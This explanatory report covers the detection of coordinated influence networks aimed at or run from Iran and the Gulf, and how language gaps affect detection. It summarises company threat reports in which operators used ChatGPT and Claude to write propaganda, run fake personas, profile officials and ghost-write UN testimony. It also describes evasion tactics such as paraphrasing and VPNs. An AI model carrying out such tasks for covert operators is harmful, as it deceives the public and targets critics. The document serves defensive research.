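# Detecting coordinated AI-generated influence networks in Arabic, Persian and other under-resourced languages

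## How influence networks work and why language matters to catching them

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and firms for hire run such operations, mostly through fake social media accounts that pose as ordinary people, journalists or local news outlets. To catch one, an investigator has to find the accounts and then show that the same people control them. Technology companies and researchers developed most of their methods for doing this on English and a few other European languages, but many operators and many of the people they target use Arabic, Persian, Urdu, Azerbaijani or Kurdish.

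Iran alone makes this a large gap. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has disrupted 41 covert networks from Iran since it began reporting on them, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Only Russia has more, with 53, and China is third with 14. These totals include only networks Meta caught, so they partly reflect where its investigators looked. Meta identified some use of generative AI by every network in the same report, from a single profile picture to automated production of text, images and video.

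### Why Meta looks for deception

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) is Meta's term for accounts working together under false identities to mislead people about who they are. Meta's policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, limits the term to sophisticated cases, in which false identities are central and the operators take steps to evade detection or look authentic. If the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta also calls it foreign interference.

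Gleicher (2019), writing as the company's head of cybersecurity policy in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, described the target of its CIB policy as campaigns that "seek to manipulate public debate". An earlier version of the policy made that aim a condition, but the current version does not. CIB and influence operations therefore overlap but are not the same. For example, a ministry that secretly pays real commentators is running an influence operation, though it may not use any fake accounts.

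Meta removes these networks for deception, regardless of what they post. It does so partly because much of what they post is true, or is an opinion that many real people hold. Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that posed as grassroots news sources in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa and promoted mainly authentic articles. Banning accounts for pretending to be local affects only the network and avoids harming the newspapers and their honest readers, as a ban on the articles would have done. It also spares Meta from ruling on political truth in countries it may understand poorly.

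The approach also suits under-resourced languages because a reviewer can notice that one person runs forty accounts without evaluating an argument in Persian. Someone still has to read the posts, though, to judge whether an identity is false. In a network that Meta attributed to the public relations wing of Pakistan's military, fake accounts posed as people from Balochistan. They used Balochi names and stolen photographs of people in regional dress, and they praised Balochi culture. A reviewer who knows the province is much more likely to recognize such accounts as fake.

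### The life of a network

*Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations into ten phases, called the Online Operations Kill Chain. The model covers fraud and espionage as well as influence operations. Not every operation goes through all ten phases, but blocking any phase an operation relies on can disrupt at least part of it.

The first phase is acquiring assets. Any operation needs an IP address and accounts, and usually an email address or phone number; larger ones rent offices and register companies. AI changes this phase least, though it can speed up routine tasks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

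Next the operators disguise what they have acquired. For years they used stolen photographs or computer-generated faces. Meta now reports "full-stack synthetic personas", for which AI supplies the portrait, videos of the same invented person, the biography and even research articles under that person's name. The Pakistani network used AI to make videos of photorealistic journalists conducting interviews. Operators also invent institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers an Iranian and a Russian operation that between them used false-front journalists and a think tank.

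In the next two phases, operators gather information and then coordinate and plan. The Pakistani operators used AI tools to pick out potential targets. The Chinese operators had ChatGPT draft and polish their work reports. OpenAI says one of these reports discussed keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not detect the coordination.

Operators may then test a platform's defences, for example by posting several versions of a message to learn which ones stay up. They keep evading detection for as long as the operation runs. Nimmo and Hutchins cite an anti-vaccine network that wrote the French word "vaccin" as "vaxxin" to get past keyword filters. Other operators route their traffic through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. With a language model, operators can phrase one message in a hundred ways with little effort, which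 weakens any detector that searches for copied text.

The kill chain splits posting into two phases. In indiscriminate engagement, or "post and pray", operators publish content and make no visible effort to reach anybody. In targeted engagement, they put it in front of a chosen audience through advertisements, hashtags, replies or direct messages. Operators now use AI to write for both phases. In the Pakistani case, it produced polished English and Urdu prose for pages, websites and comments, while the Chinese operators asked it for short, colloquial comments in bulk. The ninth phase, compromising assets, means breaking into other people's accounts. Spies do this more than propagandists, but some operations combine espionage and propaganda.

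The last step is enabling longevity, which in practice usually means returning after removal. An Iranian network that Meta removed in late 2025 came back quickly with new accounts but gave up its elaborate personas and turned almost entirely to commenting. A takedown can therefore lower an operation's quality even when it does not end it. Nimmo and Hutchins count a returning network as a new operation only if it has changed most of its methods for acquiring and disguising assets.

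The order of the phases matters for detection. Nimmo and Hutchins imagine a network that registers accounts through one obscure email provider and gives them all computer-generated faces. A platform that learns to spot this combination can stop the next batch before the accounts post anything. At that stage there is no text to read, so it doesn't matter whether the operators planned to write in English or Kurdish.

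People still do much of the work in influence operations. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of AI agents are running such operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people provide strategy and local knowledge while models translate and produce large amounts of varied content. Human staff leave traces of their own, such as work reports and payments.

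### Who can see what

Three kinds of defender watch these phases, and each sees a different part.

A platform such as Facebook or X has records of which devices and internet addresses an account uses, who administers a page and who pays for its advertisements. It can use these records to connect accounts that never interact in public. It can see little of what happens on other companies' services, a limit that Meta acknowledges.

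A model provider, the company that runs an AI model, can see the operators' instructions in their own words, along with the drafts and any documents they upload. One user in the Chinese cases told ChatGPT that the accounts they ran were a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. But the provider does not automatically learn where the text ends up, and it can no longer see what operators do once they switch to another tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different points in their work. If they run an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider sees the prompts.

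Outside researchers, including academics, journalists and specialist firms, work from public posts and websites. They cannot see logins or prompts, but they can follow a persona across platforms more freely than any single company can. Nimmo and Hutchins caution against treating these distinctions as strict, since public sources sometimes expose much of an operation's infrastructure.

The strongest cases combine evidence from an AI company and a social media platform. According to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024), the company traced comments written with ChatGPT to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. It shared its findings, and Meta then confirmed the Instagram account's Iranian connection. In another case, Meta passed its findings on the Russian network in Africa to OpenAI, which investigated independently and removed the operators from its own service.

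These defenders depend on language to different degrees. A login record looks much the same whether the account posts in Arabic or English, but the model provider has to understand the operators' prompts. Outside researchers depend on reading the most, because their evidence is mostly public text and images.

### How far an operation spreads

Finding a network does not tell anyone whether it mattered. Investigators often rate impact on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, co-author of the kill chain, proposed in 2020 in a paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories by how far their content travels:

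- Category One: one community on one platform.
- Category Two: one community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
- Category Three: several communities across several platforms.
- Category Four: mainstream media amplify the content.
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: the operation triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

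OpenAI rated a Chinese campaign of comments and cartoons against US tariffs as Category One. The campaign's posts on X drew little or no visible engagement.

The scale measures spread. Brookings explains that it lets analysts gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted, which makes it quick to use but leaves out persuasion. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it also underrates operations that do not need a wide audience, such as fake personas that slowly build relationships inside a community. A team has to follow Persian-language news to notice a Category Four breakout in Persian, so a low rating from a team that does not may only reflect the lack of monitoring.

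### Why large languages can lack resources

Roughly 400 million people speak Arabic, and more than 100 million speak Persian, counting the varieties of Afghanistan and Tajikistan. The web has plenty of text in both languages, but they are under-resourced in that they have little labelled safety data, few tests and few trained reviewers relative to their number of speakers. Labelled safety data consists of posts that knowledgeable people have marked with categories such as incitement, spam or harmless. A classifier, a model that assigns content or accounts to categories, learns from these examples, and it learns badly when they are few or of the wrong kind.

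Training classifiers on the wrong kind of text is a constant problem in Arabic. News sites and official documents use Modern Standard Arabic, which people learn at school and hardly anyone speaks at home. On social media, many people write as they speak, in Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf, Iraqi or North African dialects that have no fixed spelling. Even the word for "now" varies, from *al-an* in the standard language to *dilwa'ti* in Cairo, *halla'* in Damascus, *al-hin* in much of the Gulf and *daba* in Morocco. Much of this vocabulary is new to a classifier trained mostly on news text. Many users also type Arabic in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that English lacks, so that *habibi* ("my dear") becomes "7abibi".

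Persian varies less from region to region within Iran, but its written and spoken forms differ. "I want" is *mikhaham* in formal text and *mikham* in conversation, and people use the conversational form in posts. Persian speakers also sometimes write in Latin letters, with no agreed spelling.

The neighbouring languages pose similar problems, often with less data. Urdu has a very large number of speakers, many of whom type it in Latin script. Azerbaijani uses the Latin alphabet in the Republic of Azerbaijan and an Arabic-based one in Iran, so a tool built for one script may be useless for the other. Kurdish is probably the worst supplied of the five. Its two main varieties, Kurmanji and Sorani, differ in grammar and usually in script. Schroeder and colleagues raise the same concern about African languages and point out that a shortage of data may hamper attackers as well as defenders. A model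 that writes poor Sorani will produce less convincing propaganda in it, though newer models may overcome this limit.

### Three languages in one operation

An operation might be called "Persian" because of its operator language, in which the operators work and write their prompts, its output language, in which the posts are written, or its audience language, which the people it targets speak. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes operators with likely links to Iran who prompted ChatGPT in Persian and received short comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as locals then posted on X. Weak Persian tools would have hindered the model provider in that case, but the platform needed only English and Spanish tools. If operators aim Persian posts at Iranians, the platform needs Persian tools too.

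A network can also post in a language other than the main one of the country it targets. In an Iran-based network that targeted Azerbaijan, Meta found Russian-speaking personas who claimed to live in Moscow, imitating the Azerbaijani diaspora there.

### What it means for a detector to work

A signal is any observable trace that helps to tell a coordinated network from unconnected users. Recall is the share of real cases that a detector finds, so a detector that catches 80 of a platform's 100 fake accounts has a recall of 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, so 10 mistakes among 1,000 genuine accounts make a rate of 1 per cent. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real, whether or not the detector flags them. Where genuine users vastly outnumber fake ones, the base rate is very low, and even a small false positive rate can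 produce far more wrong flags than correct ones.

A detector transfers when it stays accurate in a language it was not built for. When it doesn't transfer, its recall can drop, so it misses networks, or its false positive rate can rise, so the platform punishes ordinary speakers of the language. An overall accuracy figure from a mostly English test can hide both failures.

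## Iranian operations in the reports of Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Meta have described at least ten cases of covert Iranian influence activity since August 2024. In most of these cases, the operators work in Persian but write mainly for foreigners, most often in English. Weak Arabic and Persian detection tools may do more harm than the cases suggest, because companies can only report the networks they catch. Several of the cases also have an Arabic or Persian part that the published account covers in only a line or two.

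### Storm-2035

Storm-2035 is Microsoft's name for an Iranian group; the company uses "Storm" and a number as a temporary label for groups it has not firmly identified. In August 2024, Microsoft reported that Storm-2035 ran websites posing as American news outlets, some for left-leaning readers and some for conservatives, and that it probably used AI tools to rework articles from real publications. It also described a second Iranian group, Sefid Flood, which impersonates activist groups in the countries it targets and tries to stir up disorder and distrust of the authorities. Microsoft saw both as part of Iran's effort to influence that year's US election.

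OpenAI drew on Microsoft's findings and announced a week later that it had banned the group's ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) reports that the operators generated long articles on US politics and world events for five websites, as well as short comments in English and Spanish that fake personas posted on X and Instagram. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives, and they mixed political comments with remarks on fashion and beauty. For some comments, the operators asked ChatGPT to rewrite what other people had posted. Most of the posts received few or no likes, shares or replies. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

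OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes related activity that turned up a few months later. Five ChatGPT accounts generated a small number of posts and articles. Four of the accounts were used only for outlets that analysts had connected to Storm-2035. The fifth generated French texts for a Storm-2035 website and English articles for the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian operation that Reuters exposed in 2018. Analysts had treated the two operations as separate, but the shared account suggested they were linked, at least through their staff. The content was mostly pro-Iranian and pro-Palestinian. When Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed in Syria, the operators also produced posts that praised Assad and denied reports that he was unpopular.

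One of the five accounts wrote long articles for al-Sarira, another Storm-2035 website, and two more wrote posts for al-Sarira's X account and two other X accounts. OpenAI does not state the language of these texts, but some were probably in Arabic, since Storm-2035 has websites in Arabic, French, Spanish and English, and al-Sarira is an Arabic name. They apparently had few readers. In January 2025 the al-Sarira account on X followed 895 accounts but had only 157 followers, and its posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI again placed the activity at the low end of Category Two.

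The people using some of the banned accounts worked on propaganda only occasionally. More often they asked ChatGPT for help with materials for teaching English and Spanish as foreign languages. Earlier investigators had also traced Iranian activity to people with a background in teaching English. If these operations recruit language teachers, the languages those teachers know may partly determine which audiences an operation targets.

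By June 2025, Storm-2035 had narrowed its activity to X. Its operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian for about a dozen comments at a time, on a few topics. OpenAI found that they separated their lines of work more carefully than in 2024. The accounts posed as residents of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela, and many had profile pictures of young women whose phones hid their faces. Comments on Latino rights and Venezuela were in Spanish, while comments on Scottish independence and Irish reunification were in English. One account that usually posted in English about Scotland switched to Spanish, perhaps because an operator mixed up the accounts.

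A typical post drew 150 to 350 views and no reactions. OpenAI lowered the operation's rating to Category One, but this mostly reflects the operation's retreat to a single platform, since it had no real audience in 2024 either.

### Bogus Bylines

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed an Iranian operation that placed articles in real publications. The operators invented seven freelance journalists and offered their articles to small and medium-sized online outlets, so OpenAI named it Bogus Bylines. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators mostly wrote their prompts in Persian and used VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

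*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how Iranian operators used ChatGPT to prepare articles for submission. They gave it an English draft and asked it to assess the text against a particular outlet's guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, and once the operators were satisfied, they asked it for a covering email to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for one of the personas, Michael Harrison, who had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook. An editor who looked him up could have found earlier articles and several profiles that seemed to confirm one another.

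The *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, ran a column about the war with Iran by "Ervin B. Hoskins", another of the seven invented authors. The column came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with material for years, and the publisher relied on that relationship instead of checking who the author was. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception, and it has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Daily Kos, a progressive American site, carried Hoskins's posts in a community section where anyone can publish without prior review. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors in Middle East Monitor, a British site.

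Mina points out that the arguments in these articles were not necessarily false. A fact-checker could have checked the Florida column line by line and found no errors.

Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the operators' social media comments Category Two. The articles' rating reflects their pickup by established media and is well above anything Storm-2035 achieved, but it is a poor measure of how many people read them. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers, but probably only a fraction of them saw any given article. Still, in OpenAI's comparison of several campaigns, those that placed material in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

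The comments did much worse. Most got a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The operators produced the comments in batches, in Persian and English, and the accounts often posted only minutes apart. More than two dozen of the batches were hostile Persian replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television station based in Britain. In their internal reports, the operators measured success by how many views the posts they commented on had received, which OpenAI considers misleading. A contractor trying to impress a client would have an obvious reason to count this way, and OpenAI thinks the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire. OpenAI could not identify the firm.

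Assessments of how much AI added differ but are compatible. OpenAI wrote that both this operation and the Russian one it exposed at the same time closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians. It gave them English that legitimate outlets were willing to publish, which Linvill thinks an Iranian operation would have found much harder to produce a few years ago. Inventing journalists is an old method, but it requires prose that gets past an editor, and language models help most with that. A Persian-speaking staff needed no such help to write the Persian replies to Iran International, so the benefit there was presumably just volume.

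According to Iran Journal, OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August 2026, yet an article appeared in October. Editors may have still been working through earlier submissions, or the operators may have found another tool. Iran Journal also notes that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

### Meta's takedowns

Meta's reports usually state how many accounts an operation ran on its platforms and how many people followed them. The March edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an Iranian network of 294 Instagram accounts, 8 Facebook accounts and 2 Pages, which Meta removed in late 2025 while it was still at an early stage. The network was an offshoot of an operation that Meta believes began on X in 2024. It mainly targeted English speakers in the United States, but a smaller, earlier component targeted Arabic speakers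 in Iraq.

The operators divided their accounts into "creators" and "amplifiers". The creators had detailed life stories, published original posts and used several high-quality AI-generated portraits. Their personas included an American political scientist with a doctorate, a women's rights activist and an Albanian satirical cartoonist. The amplifiers were simpler accounts that liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts to make them look popular. Creators also reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian figures and tagged the original authors, apparently hoping for a repost.

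About 41,000 accounts followed at least one of the operation's Instagram accounts, but Meta found negligible engagement from authentic communities. This gap is a good reason to be careful with follower counts, which are often the only audience figures Meta gives.

After the takedown, the operators returned with cruder accounts. Some were American personas that stayed mostly dormant. Others tried to hijack conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. Meta does not name the language of their comments, but Iranians discuss local protests mostly in Persian. The operation, which had started with Iraqis and moved on to Americans, had therefore probably turned to Persian speakers as well.

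Iranian operators have also shown a steady interest in Azerbaijan. In May 2025, Meta reported removing 17 Facebook accounts, 22 Pages and 21 Instagram accounts that addressed Azerbaijani speakers in Azerbaijan and Turkey. Many posed as female journalists or pro-Palestinian activists. A second network, in the March 2026 report, had 367 Facebook accounts, 360 Instagram accounts and 3 Pages. It had been active since 2022, and Meta attributes it to Azerbaijanis living in Iran and Germany. They gave their fake accounts professions, schools and relationship statuses, and commented under posts by prominent news outlets such as the BBC. About 34,000 accounts followed the Instagram accounts and 4,000 followed the Pages. Meta mentions no use of AI in this network.

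The August edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) adds a third network aimed at Azerbaijan, with 96 Instagram accounts, 15 Facebook accounts and 7 Pages. Azerbaijanis in Iran ran this one too. They created fake local news outlets, each devoted to one subject, such as religion or criticism of the European Union, and avoided openly pro-Iranian framing. They also published AI-generated images, along with videos in which AI-generated characters criticised the Azerbaijani government's domestic policies.

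About 77,200 accounts followed this network on Instagram, more than twice as many as followed its predecessor, which had almost four times as many Instagram accounts. Possible reasons include the AI videos and the decision to build news brands instead of hundreds of fake individuals, but Meta gives no engagement figures that would separate their effects.

The August report also described two small Iranian networks. One had 23 Facebook accounts, 11 Instagram accounts, 13 Pages and a Group. It mainly targeted Nigeria and South Africa, but also Kenya, Ethiopia and Sudan. Its operators posed as researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates, and overlaid photographs of local people with activist symbols. They used AI to make polished graphics, posted in local activist groups and argued against African states normalising relations with Israel. About 12,800 accounts followed the Pages and 4,200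 followed the Instagram accounts.

The other network had only 31 Instagram accounts and 4 Facebook accounts, and it targeted Americans. The operators claimed to be activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme accounts, used AI for some of the content, and tagged real journalists and politicians, hoping to collaborate with them. About 79,400 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, more than followed any other Iranian network in Meta's two 2026 reports.

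### How far Iranian operators have taken AI

Every network in the August report used AI, including all three Iranian ones, but a network counts as using AI if it has even one synthetic profile picture. The three broader trends the report describes are more informative about what has changed since 2025.

The first trend is the full-stack synthetic persona, and Meta's main example is Russian. The Iranian networks used many of the same elements, including portraits, graphics and videos, but Meta does not describe an Iranian persona produced entirely by AI.

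A commercial operation in Israel automated its commenting by connecting its fake accounts directly to an AI service, so that software could request and post relevant comments without a person typing each prompt. Meta says it disrupted several networks experimenting with such tools, but it does not identify any of them as Iranian. In the cases OpenAI has described, Iranian operators seem to have done much more by hand. Storm-2035's staff asked for a dozen comments at a time, and the staff behind Bogus Bylines adapted articles for one outlet after another.

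The third trend Meta reports is AI-generated video, which it found in networks linked to Russia and Iran and in networks run by firms for hire. In most of the cases it reviewed, forensic analysis could still distinguish AI video from real footage. This helps investigators more than it helps an Azerbaijani viewer scrolling past a clip on a phone.

### The 2026 war

The 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States gave these operations more to write about. Articles from Bogus Bylines began to appear more often in March, after the fighting had started, and generally dealt with the conflict, international politics and the consequences of American military action. The operation used AI mostly for editing, to adapt a steady supply of anti-war opinion pieces to each outlet's requirements.

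In June, Euronews' *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (2026) reported on other operators whose fake accounts were much like those Storm-2035 had run a year earlier.

Comment sections were another target. *Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) examined at least 17.5 million comments on Instagram and Facebook accounts run by European public broadcasters. Comments about Iran showed more coordinated inauthentic activity than those on any other topic. This does not measure Tehran's own activity, because Iran's opponents also had reasons to flood a discussion about it. The data run from April 2025 to March 2026, so they cover only the beginning of the war.

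### Do Iranian operators neglect Arabic and Persian readers?

The table below lists the ten cases by language. Meta tends to name countries rather than languages, so "likely" marks a language inferred from the target country or other context.

| Case | Source | Operator language | Output language | Audience language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035, August 2024 | OpenAI | Not stated | English, Spanish | English, Spanish |
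| IUVM and Storm-2035, February 2025 | OpenAI | Not stated | English, French, Spanish; likely Arabic | Likely the same |
| Azerbaijan and Turkey, May 2025 | Meta | Not stated | Azerbaijani | Azerbaijani |
| Storm-2035, June 2025 | OpenAI | Persian | English, Spanish | English, Spanish |
| Early-stage network, March 2026 | Meta | Not stated | Likely English and Arabic, later Persian | English, Arabic; later likely Persian |
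| Azerbaijan, March 2026 | Meta | Not stated | Russian for some personas; likely Azerbaijani | Likely Azerbaijani and Russian |
| Africa, August 2026 | Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Likely several, including English and Arabic |
| Azerbaijan, August 2026 | Meta | Not stated | Likely Azerbaijani | Likely Azerbaijani |
| United States, August 2026 | Meta | Not stated | Likely English | Likely English |
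| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Antoniuk | Persian | English, Persian | English, Persian |

There is little evidence that Persian is mainly the operators' language. Only two of the ten rows list Persian as the operator language, and both come from OpenAI, which could read the prompts. Most of the other operators probably worked in Persian too, since they were in Iran. But Meta traced two of the Azerbaijan networks to Azerbaijanis, who may well have planned and written in their own language.

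At least two cases, and probably four, had an Arabic or Persian component, but it was never the main one. Iraq was a secondary target for the early-stage network, as Sudan was for the network in Africa, and Bogus Bylines succeeded mainly in English. The disclosed operations therefore put most of their effort into other audiences, but they did not ignore Arabic and Persian readers. One Persian broadcaster received more than two dozen batches of hostile replies, which amounts to a sustained campaign even if few people noticed it.

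The record may also understate this activity, because an operation that wants to reach Iranians can use Telegram, which neither Meta nor OpenAI runs. A case from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, suggests what may be happening there. As Mina recounts, an operator gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who, according to Anthropic, did not know they were dealing with an impersonation. This operation may not have served the Iranian state, since Anthropic's Iran-related cases involved several actors, some of them political adversaries. Still, someone found it worthwhile to imitate one particular Iranian in detail, and a platform that looked only for mass posting would have found little.

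The early-stage network raises a similar doubt, because Meta does not say when it first noticed the Arabic accounts. They came before the American ones, but Meta reported both together, after the operation had expanded into English. Meta may have been watching from the start, or it may have noticed the Arabic accounts only once the same people began to target Americans. If the second explanation is right, an operation that had stayed in Arabic could have lasted longer.

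English dominates much less by number of accounts than by number of cases. The five Iranian networks in Meta's 2026 reports had 1,209 Facebook and Instagram accounts, not counting Pages and Groups. The two networks aimed at Azerbaijan had 838 of these, or about 69 per cent. Meta's investigators have therefore probably needed Azerbaijani more than any other under-resourced language in recent Iranian cases, and researchers study it far less than Arabic or Persian.

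## Gulf operations and networks aimed at Arabic and Persian speakers

Company threat reports mention the Arab Gulf states far less often than they mention Iran. The networks in Meta's March 2026 report came from Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan, and those in Meta's August report came from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) named Russia, China, Iran and a commercial company in Israel. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the clear exception, as it attributes one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

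Gulf operations are not always in Arabic. Much of the Emirati campaign was aimed at readers in Europe and at the United Nations. Meanwhile, Israeli, Russian and exiled Iranian operators have all targeted Arabic or Persian speakers.

### Twitter's removals in 2019 and 2020

Fake accounts are so common in Gulf politics that people there have a name for them, "electronic flies", and people in Sudan call them "electronic chickens". *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* (2026), a report from the UNESCO Chair on Data, Media and Society at the University of South Carolina, describes how thousands of bots spread messages attacking Qatar in 2017, when Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with it.

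Twitter later exposed several networks of this kind. In September 2019 it removed more than 4,000 accounts operating from the UAE, which posted mainly about Qatar and Yemen, and 267 more that it traced to DotDev, a technology company working in the UAE and Egypt. That December it removed 5,929 accounts at the core of a much larger Saudi network, and named a Saudi marketing firm, Smaat, as the operator. In April 2020 it removed 5,350 accounts connected to Saudi Arabia and about 2,500 to El Fagr, an Egyptian media group. Facebook had meanwhile linked a network to people associated with the Saudi government.

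### An operation linked to Emirati officials

In 2026, Anthropic disrupted a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the UAE bans as a terrorist organisation. A single user ran the campaign through an AI persona called "Deadshot", hosted on a private platform. A standing instruction file, used in hundreds of sessions, gave Claude the mission of helping to dismantle the Brotherhood worldwide.

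The campaign included about 300 fake influencer accounts, which the user funded. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, blaming the Sudanese Brotherhood for regional instability. Internal documents described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset".

Most of the other work took place away from social media. The user set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports under its name. Claude also helped profile 18 members of the European Parliament and compile dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent human rights experts, who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The user also borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group and had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council without mentioning the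 UAE.

Anthropic is inconsistent about whether this testimony reached its audience. Its overview of trends refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study the company says it cannot confirm that any of it reached its intended audience. Anthropic put the operation in Category Three on the Breakout Scale because it ran across several platforms.

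Anthropic has high confidence in the link to UAE officials. Its published evidence includes the instruction file, which named senior officials as the intended recipients, and documents the user prepared for them. A contractor hoping to win the officials' business might have prepared the same documents, so Anthropic is presumably also relying on account data it has not published.

### Sudan and the limits of "UAE-aligned"

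Sudan's civil war began in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group with close ties to the UAE, which denies arming it. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* documents three networks on X that mostly promoted the RSF, attacked Islamists and took positions close to the UAE's. Together they had more than 27,000 fake accounts, and the report analyses over 250,000 of their posts, in Arabic, English, Persian, Turkish and French.

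The first network had a small coordinating core and thousands of accounts that broadcast messages but rarely talked to anyone. The accounts worked in regional cells, each with its own storylines, so those discussing Yemen may not have resembled those discussing Sudan. After the RSF captured El Fasher, a city in Darfur, in October 2025, the second network ran coordinated hashtag campaigns that presented the takeover as a recovery and a return to normal life. UN investigators found that the takeover bore the "hallmarks of genocide". The third network consisted of AI "reply guys", accounts that had similar biographies, repeated the same slogans and answered real users' posts in synthetic-sounding language.

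This is good evidence of coordination, but "UAE-aligned" describes what the accounts promoted and does not establish who ran them. Sudan's army and its supporters use similar methods. In April 2026 Beam Reports, a Sudanese outlet that checks facts and tracks online manipulation, described a coordinated campaign promoting an alliance between the army and Iran.

A smaller case in English raises the same problem. Transformer's *Is the UAE running an AI influence campaign?* describes bot-like accounts on X that praised the UAE's AI policy in conversations about other subjects. One replied to news of senior staff leaving OpenAI by praising the UAE's ability to attract talent. The Emirati government might have commissioned these accounts, or a company might have done so to please it.

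A network's message can be a misleading clue to its sponsor. One network in Meta's August report supported the UAE government, but Meta attributed it to people in Russia, some of whom it had previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that interfered in the 2016 US election. The network had 16 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and a Group, and spent about $27,600 on advertisements. Some of its videos were meant to influence court proceedings over an Interpol extradition request in the UAE and Azerbaijan, which may explain why it supported the UAE government.

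The same network also targeted Syria and Libya. In Libya it posed as local news agencies and criticised Italy and the International Criminal Court. Its operators used proxy servers and registered accounts with phone numbers from the places where their personas claimed to live. By the distinction used here, it was a foreign network aimed partly at Arabic speakers rather than a Gulf operation.

Gulf influence also takes forms that a search for fake accounts would miss. An opinion article in Middle East Eye describes real commentators who promote Emirati positions at foreign universities, alongside websites that imitate news outlets.

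### Firms with unnamed clients

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote posts and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a real user's post, depending on the persona's politics and the client's aims. It also wrote replies in the appropriate language and drafted prompts for image generators.

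The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the operator favored long-term contact and had the personas express mostly moderate opinions, which would make the accounts harder to notice. The clients came from several countries, all outside the United States. Anthropic thought the clients' narratives looked like those of state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm any state's involvement, and its summary does not name the clients. This is not enough evidence to call the network a Gulf operation, even if some of the messages suited a Gulf government.

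The connection is stronger in a case from June 2026. Anthropic banned an account building a surveillance platform for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The software sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, politics and social group. It produced briefings in formal Arabic that scored opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives. Anthropic concluded that the customers were probably Arabic speakers in the Gulf, but did not identify them.

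The vendor was also preparing more than 255 synthetic accounts, with posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German. Some personas supported the Iranian government and others opposed it. Anthropic found the project at the pilot stage and does not believe anyone had used the accounts yet. If the customers were Gulf governments, the project was both a Gulf operation and a network aimed partly at Arabic and Persian speakers.

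### PRISONBREAK

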